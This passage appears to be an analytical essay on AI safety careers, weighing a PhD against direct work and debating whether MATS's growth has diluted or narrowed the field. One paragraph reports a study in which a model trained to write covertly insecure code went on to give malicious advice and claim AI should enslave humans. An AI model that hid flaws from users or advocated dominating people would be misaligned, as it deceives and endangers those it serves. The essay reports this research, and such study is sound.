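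The model assumes that a unit of research is equally valuable in any year. It also assumes that the student finishes, stays in the field and reaches full productivity at once, while the employee never improves. If the employee's output instead rises to 1.5 units a year after the fifth year, the break-even point moves only from 6.25 years to about 6.7. The length of the degree matters more. The break-even point is 7.1 years for a PhD of 5.7 years, the American median, and 4.4 years for a British PhD of three and a half years.

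Nobody knows *T*, and planning around a single best guess can give the wrong answer. With *q* at 3 and *s* at 0.5, the totals are:

| Years for which human research stays useful | Direct work | PhD route |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 17.5 |

A person who is certain of having six years should go straight to work. For someone who thinks two years and ten years are equally likely, which also averages six, direct work still yields 6 units on average, but the PhD route yields 9.25. The PhD average is higher because the student loses little if time is short and gains a lot if it is long.

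The forecasts published in 2026 vary much more widely than that. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it does so this century. The median expert answered 2050. The three milestones differ, and human researchers might stay useful for some time after Legg's. A student who starts an American PhD in autumn 2027 would reach the break-even point between late 2033 and late 2034, after Legg's date and well before the other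 two.

Lawsen reached a similar conclusion about uncertainty from a forecast on the website Metaculus. In early 2023 its median date for AGI was July 2027, but forecasters still gave a 41% chance that AGI would come after January 2029, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. Lawsen therefore divided 41 by 91 and estimated that delaying a career by six years would leave it with 45% of its value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it made the person a bit more than twice as effective. He didn't trust the forecast that far, and thought the greater uncertainty was another reason not to plan around the median.

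He concluded that how well a person suits a particular PhD matters more than timelines, and the model partly supports this. If a PhD makes someone only 1.5 times as productive, the break-even point rises from 6.25 years to 10. At 1.2 times, it is 17.5 years, and a PhD that doesn't make someone more productive never breaks even.

But a commenter on Lawsen's post argued that early work is worth more, because the field is still small and later researchers build on it. The commenter estimated that, for work that helps the field grow, a year now could be worth three to ten times a year a decade later, and thought the effect on research could also be large. If the value of work falls by a steady percentage each year, and work now is worth three times as much as work in ten years, the PhD route still comes out ahead for the person who expects either two or ten years, by 5.0 to 4.2. If work now is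 worth ten times as much, direct work comes out narrowly ahead, by 3.1 to 2.9. Lawsen replied that some effects make later work more valuable. For example, research leads may become more valuable as more juniors arrive who need direction, and people working shortly before AGI will know better what it looks like.

### What employers want

AI safety employers, like PhD programmes, have too few supervisors, and MATS Research found in 23 interviews in late 2025 that this makes them selective about whom they hire. People who have just finished a short programme therefore find it harder to get a job.

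Hiring mistakes are very damaging to these employers, so they trust people who have worked with the candidate. A reference from a known safety researcher counts for more than a degree, an interview or even a publication. Academic references count for little because, as the report puts it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A PhD student whose advisor is unknown in AI safety could spend five years without getting the reference these employers want, while a MATS participant may get one in ten weeks.

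Ten weeks may be too short to convince employers, who complained that even a three-month project often fails to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A PhD is long enough to show the difference. Some employers, however, wanted four-week trials in their own organisations, even shorter than a fellowship, so that they could assess four or five times as many people.

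John Teichman, who did the interviews, calls the report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also runs one of the fellowships whose references are described as so valuable in the report, and it asks for donations at the end of the report. Still, the complaint about three-month projects is easier to believe because it is awkward for MATS.

Most technical employers currently want what MATS calls Iterators, people who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. Employers expect to need fewer juniors for this work within two to five years, because AI will do more of it. Most of the technical organisations expect Connectors, who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years. That would favour the kind of person Gleave wants to train. But Teichman said in a discussion of the report that most organisations have had one Connector, the founder, and everyone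 else has worked on that person's agenda. There may be few such jobs even if demand grows.

### Which skills will AI replace?

Experiments in 2026 mostly support the employers' expectation, with one complication. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set AI agents to work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and the best methods they devised beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. So when a failure was easy to measure, the agents did more than carry out other people's plans.

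AI has been much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% isn't far above that. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), two scored near chance and one scored below it.

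For now, research taste looks more worth spending years learning than the ability to run experiments. The human score also reflects how hard taste is to teach, since people disagreed with the experts' labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Someone who starts a PhD in 2027 is betting that models will still be poor judges in the 2030s, and two rounds of one test can't show whether they will be.

Automation could also weaken Gleave's case for an advisor. If agents can run a six-month experiment in a few days, a beginner can learn from results almost as often as from weekly meetings. Gleave already accepts that working without a mentor may do little harm in fields where experiments are quick, such as mechanistic interpretability. But someone still has to notice when the agents have done the work badly. Employers told MATS in interviews that experienced engineers catch poorly designed AI-written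 code, while juniors often accept it and produce tangled code that somebody has to rewrite. This is a reason to learn to write code by hand, as ARENA's participants do, even if they later leave most of it to AI.

### Doing both

Many people take both routes. Some MATS alumni go on to a PhD, and some PhD students join a fellowship during their degree, which lets them learn about safety from people outside their department.

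Bilal Chughtai recommends applying for PhDs soon after a programme such as MATS or ARENA. In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024, he points out that many people leave these programmes without a firm plan and that independent grants have become harder to get. An application takes a few days to a few weeks and costs about $80. Applicants who meet the December deadlines usually start the following September, so they have most of a year to look for something better and can turn the place down if they find it.

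The programme also helps with the PhD application. Admissions committees at good PhD programmes want evidence of research ability and letters from established researchers who have supervised the applicant. A MATS participant can leave with both, while ARENA participants have less to write about because their project lasts only one week.

Chughtai also stresses that students can leave a PhD if a better opportunity comes up. This makes the degree less of a gamble on AI timelines than the model implies, since someone who sees AI advancing faster than expected needn't stay for five years. But he warns that students who quit may upset their advisors and harm the wider safety community. Advisors who have lost one student this way may well hesitate to take another.

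Chughtai had applied for a PhD the previous year, after a safety research programme and about a year of technical work, though he was not sure he wanted one. He received several good offers and gradually became excited about going, but wrote that he still might not do it.

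## Has growth lowered quality or narrowed the field?

MATS's first four cohorts produced about 157 alumni. By January 2026, MATS had 446, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that MATS sponsors. Some people in the field were already worried about growth when MATS was still small.

### The early worry

In October 2022 Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote that much of the work of building the field might be making the world worse. At the time, Lightcone ran a Berkeley office for people working on risks from AI, including MATS participants. It decided to close the office in early 2023, and Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace explained why in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Habryka disliked that people were starting to treat skill at machine learning as skill at alignment. Pace would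 have preferred to get to know MATS participants at a four-day workshop and then invest in a few of the best, instead of hosting many of them for two and a half months. Habryka also suspected that part of his gloom was just discomfort at seeing his social circle become more professional.

Others worried about the people who bring newcomers into the field. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* points out that many of them aren't experts in AI safety or machine learning, and have an incentive not to worry much about whether their arguments are solid. The fear was that newcomers would arrive faster than experienced people could teach them, and would pick up weak arguments from each other.

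Ryan Kidd of MATS replied in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) that he thought most participants would have ended up in AI anyway, since the typical one was already a master's or PhD student in a technical subject. To attract people who cared about the danger from AI, MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack groups, on specialist job boards and on LessWrong. It also paid much less than an industry internship and, unlike MLAB, required the background knowledge of an introductory AI safety course.

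Some participants might still go on to work on capabilities, making AI more powerful. Kidd estimated that one more typical participant working on safety would offset five to ten more typical capabilities researchers. At that rate, a cohort that accidentally produced five capabilities researchers would lose the value of at most one safety participant. But the estimate covers only typical capabilities researchers, most of whom Kidd thought did pointless work such as image generation. One exceptional capabilities researcher could matter far more than ten typical ones.

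Kidd also wanted participants to question their mentors' assumptions and noted that they spent far more time with each other than with their mentors. One reader thought this could make dilution worse, because beginners who rely on other beginners miss what experienced people could teach them.

### The argument of November 2025

By late 2025 Kidd wanted the field to grow much faster. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he admitted that he didn't really understand the concern about dilution. He argued that if recruitment brings in weak people, grantmakers and selective programmes such as MATS can turn them away.

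Habryka replied that this is harder than it sounds, because people who want the field's money and status have a reason to undermine attempts to filter them out, which makes every sign of quality less reliable. Some who get in may then push for lower standards, which he thinks has happened at elite universities. Kidd answered that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years and that he didn't feel much pressure to lower it.

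Habryka was astonished, because he thought the median MATS participant had obviously been getting worse for several cohorts and had assumed that MATS accepted this as a trade-off for growth. He wrote that by the end of a programme, half the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk" (a threat to humanity's survival). He conceded that they might be better machine learning researchers than earlier participants, but he was sure that they contributed less to the field.

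Kidd responded that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. He added that mentors' ratings of participants, participants' later jobs, and their scores on CodeSignal, a standardised coding test, had all consistently improved.

The acceptance rates are weak evidence, because they fall whenever more people apply, whether or not the new applicants are any good. Habryka pointed out that his own theory predicts a falling rate, since it concerns what happens when many people compete for a place. He guessed that the ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine learning skill.

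Kidd said this was basically correct and a good thing, so he and Habryka agree on much of what has happened. Kidd judges MATS by whether participants can carry out the research their mentors want, while Habryka wants people who understand the problem well enough to see which research is worth doing. A cohort could easily improve by Kidd's standard while getting worse by Habryka's.

Kidd rejected the claim that half the participants couldn't explain the risk, but neither man had tested it. Simon Lermen, who attended the fourth cohort in 2023 and the eighth in 2025, suggested asking applicants basic questions, such as why a trained system might start to seek power, and having them answer without the internet or a language model. One commenter warned that applicants could prepare for such a test. People already in the programme would have no reason to prepare if they took it anonymously, and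 their answers would show, with fairly little effort, how many of them could explain the risk.

Lermen had the impression that quality had fallen slightly between the fourth cohort and the eighth. The fourth had more people who greatly impressed him, but also more who were very incompetent. In the eighth, he met some who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though he believed most were very concerned about it. He has also written that people strongly convinced of the danger were the exception in both cohorts, so their rarity in 2025 is poor evidence of a decline.

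If Lermen is right, the cohorts have become more uniform, which could matter more than any change in average quality. Another commenter guessed that early participants, who had sought out an obscure field, were a bit worse on average but included more outstanding people, and so had more impact overall. The commenter called this mostly armchair reasoning.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who mentors at MATS, doesn't much mind whether technical researchers care about existential risk, but he wants them to be determined to understand how intelligence works. Most of the projects he saw at the poster session at the end of a recent programme looked shallow to him. He accepted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months, but few projects seemed to be heading towards it.

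He blamed the incentives, because a participant's career benefits most from a project that other people can see and assess, even if the mentor would prefer three months of careful thought. Ngo had spent most of a 2017 internship thinking about AI safety and produced only a few blog posts, but he believes it made him think more deeply afterwards. For his latest MATS group, he chose people who seemed happy to do the same. A would-be applicant with no technical background replied that mentors like this had been incredibly difficult to find.

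### What the selection data show

Some of Kidd's claims can be checked against *MATS fellow selection*, a May 2026 analysis of applications and mentor ratings. It is anonymous, which is a reason for caution, but whoever wrote it seems to have had detailed internal records.

From the sixth cohort (summer 2024) to the ninth (winter 2026), mentors' average rating of participants stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and the share in the "high quality" range stayed at roughly 25 to 35%. Ratings didn't fall, but they also didn't show the consistent rise that Kidd's account would suggest. Kidd may have been thinking of earlier cohorts, which the analysis doesn't cover, and the ninth hadn't begun when he was writing.

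Participants' quality could have risen or fallen while ratings stayed flat, because the mentors changed too. One mentor may give an 8 to a fast programmer and another an 8 to an original thinker. Mentors may also compare participants with others they have supervised, so a stronger cohort could get the same marks as a weaker one. Comparing the same mentors' ratings across several cohorts would be fairer, and Habryka asked whether MATS had ratings broken down this way. Mentors score four aspects of a participant's performance, but the scores mostly rise and fall together, so they probably wouldn't reveal someone who runs experiments well but understands the wider problem badly.

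The coding scores are even harder to interpret. In three cohorts, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher CodeSignal score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one roughly 70 to 78% of the time. Yet among the people admitted to those cohorts, the score had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings.

Coding ability may still matter. Mentors rate only the people who got in, most of whom presumably code well, so they differ less in coding ability than applicants do. Those who got in despite a poor coding score probably had some other strength. Suppose that MATS admits people whose marks for coding and research add up to 15. One person might have 6 for coding and 9 for research, and another the reverse. If both skills matter equally, these two will do equally well, and coding will look irrelevant. To find out how much coding matters, MATS would have to admit some people regardless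 of their scores.

The analysis recommends giving CodeSignal less weight or dropping it. It also concludes that selection as a whole is very uncertain, since everything in the applications together explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Those figures share the weakness of covering only successful applicants. Still, they give reason to doubt Kidd's answer to dilution, which was that programmes like his could filter out weak people at a later stage.

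### Has MATS become ordinary machine learning training?

Critics also accuse MATS of narrowing the field. Some think it has become too much like the rest of machine learning, while others think it is too isolated from other machine learning research.

One critic in the November 2025 discussion claimed that MATS had "kicked out" almost all the mentors working on the real problems of alignment and replaced them with people working on easy, useless ones. Kidd said this referred to two mentors. He said that both did important research, but one seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a trainee researcher, and both had plenty of support from another programme, PIBBSS. The critic agreed that those were the two, admitted knowing no details, and called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered.

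Kidd himself describes an increasing shift from theoretical mentors to empirical ones, which two departures alone would not show. Another commenter counted about six mentors in an early cohort who worked on the theory of agency, the study of what it means for a system to pursue goals. In a recent track on agency, the same commenter counted only two such mentors out of five, even though MATS had more mentors overall by then.

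MATS leaves much of this choice to outsiders. *MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which MATS picks advisors, the advisors pick mentors and the mentors pick participants, so that the programme can support research its own staff don't fully understand. This gives the advisors a lot of power. For winter 2025, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 participants. MATS took around 40 mentors and 80 participants. Kidd says MATS deliberately includes some mentors for diversity. Habryka thinks the programme's biggest problem is that almost nobody on its staff is a great researcher, which makes it harder for them to steer.

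MATS has broadened its range of research topics. A participant in the winter 2023–24 cohort estimated that between a third and a half of its projects were in mechanistic interpretability, and feared that many strong engineers were entering the subject without being able to judge its usefulness. The organisers promised in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* to reduce interpretability's dominance and to support mentors in AI governance. MATS had at least four governance mentors by the following summer. In winter 2025 it cut the share of interpretability and took on more work on evaluations and on overseeing and controlling AI. Covering more topics looks sensible after Redwood's experience with REMIX. But the organisers also promised in the retrospective to test more applicants for software engineering ability, a direction Habryka dislikes.

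Empirical work can be deep. Daniel Tan, a participant in the winter 2025 cohort, co-wrote a paper with seven others on what they called emergent misalignment. They trained a language model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class. The experiment is simple, but it revealed something surprising about how models learn. The paper had 127 citations by the count on MATS's website, while several others from the same cohort had fewer than ten, so an average would be a poor measure of what the cohort achieved.

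Another worry is that MATS trains staff for the companies building the most powerful AI. Kidd estimates that about 2% of alumni, or about nine of 446, work on capabilities at these companies. In 2023 he was prepared to accept one to five per cohort, and even if his estimate is somewhat low, it is close to the bottom of that range.

The 2% excludes the 22% of alumni who, by Kidd's figures, work on safety at for-profit companies. Some critics believe that this work mainly makes the companies look responsible, or that charitable money shouldn't pay to train staff for such rich employers. Kidd disagrees but calls the first concern valid. In 2024, at least, MATS was not an easy way into these companies. Most participants in that year's extension hoped to join one, but five months later MATS could find no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and done so.

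Even a few participants moving into capabilities work could matter. Someone who helped recruit for alignment workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled that the workshops' most obvious effect on any participant was to lead one to leave a job outside machine learning and work on capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter thought the workshops had probably done good overall, but warned that a programme has little control over what people do with the interest it gives them.

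### Or a closed circle?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that AI safety has grown out of several overlapping groups, many of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They studied the field's web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. In their view, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in this community. A student might discover the field through a club, learn what matters from its forums, take a job the field recommends and then read its research on the same forums.

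Kidd's 2023 advertising policy fits this description well because it was meant to reach people who were already nearby. MATS advertised more widely that summer, with a Twitter post and mentions on a popular YouTube channel, but Kidd initially saw no great influx from them. Insiders still have an advantage when they apply. According to the selection analysis, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helps an applicant more than any other kind. Such a reference predicts mentors' later ratings only modestly, and it mostly overlaps with what the rest of the application shows. The analysis nevertheless recommends pointing these references out to reviewers, which would probably increase the advantage.

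According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, MATS and ARENA also depend on a tight circle of donors connected to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, the best known of them, is also Transformer's main funder. When donors, researchers and employers share offices and friends, they can mistake agreement among themselves for evidence. The article also reports that David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and some were too busy. Others said they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, which is close to admitting that the field is insular.

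Researchers who don't read outside their circle may waste time repeating others' work. Stephen Casper made this criticism of safety-minded interpretability researchers in *EIS V Blind spots in AI safety interpretability research* (2023). A reader suggested that causal scrubbing, the method REMIX relied on, might be an example. To the reader, it seemed closely related to work by the academics Geiger, Icard and Potts that safety-minded researchers as a group didn't seem to have engaged with deeply, but the reader hadn't looked closely and wasn't sure. Academics who study language processing have similarly complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

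Casper has since worked with some of the people he had criticised. He co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with many others, including researchers from MATS, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. Writing a paper together doesn't prove that such a large group have all read each other's work.

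The field is not unusually closed compared with AI ethics, which concentrates on harms such as bias. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) examined 6,442 papers on the two subjects from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one subject or the other, and that the two were about equally inward-looking. Nearly 2,900 of the papers were purely about safety, so plenty of safety research reaches outside reviewers. But the study identified safety papers partly by keywords, so its sample will include many authors with no connection to MATS or LessWrong.

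Results from MATS's 2024 extension are more direct evidence. About 75% of its 36 participants published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS gives incompatible figures for peer-reviewed work. It says in one place that 57% of those who published had work accepted by a conference (about 43% of the whole group), and in another that 57% of the whole group published a peer-reviewed paper. Only 18 people took part in the follow-up, so neither percentage is precise, and some of the acceptances may have been for workshops, which are usually easier to get into than the main conference.

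Even by the lower figure, many participants had their work checked by people outside the programme. These reviewers are often overworked, and some have had ChatGPT write their reviews, but they have no particular reason to favour MATS. They mostly judge whether a paper is sound and interesting to other machine learning researchers, not whether it will make AI safer. Participants also tended to plan the extension around conference deadlines, which adds to the pressure for visible results that Ngo complained about.
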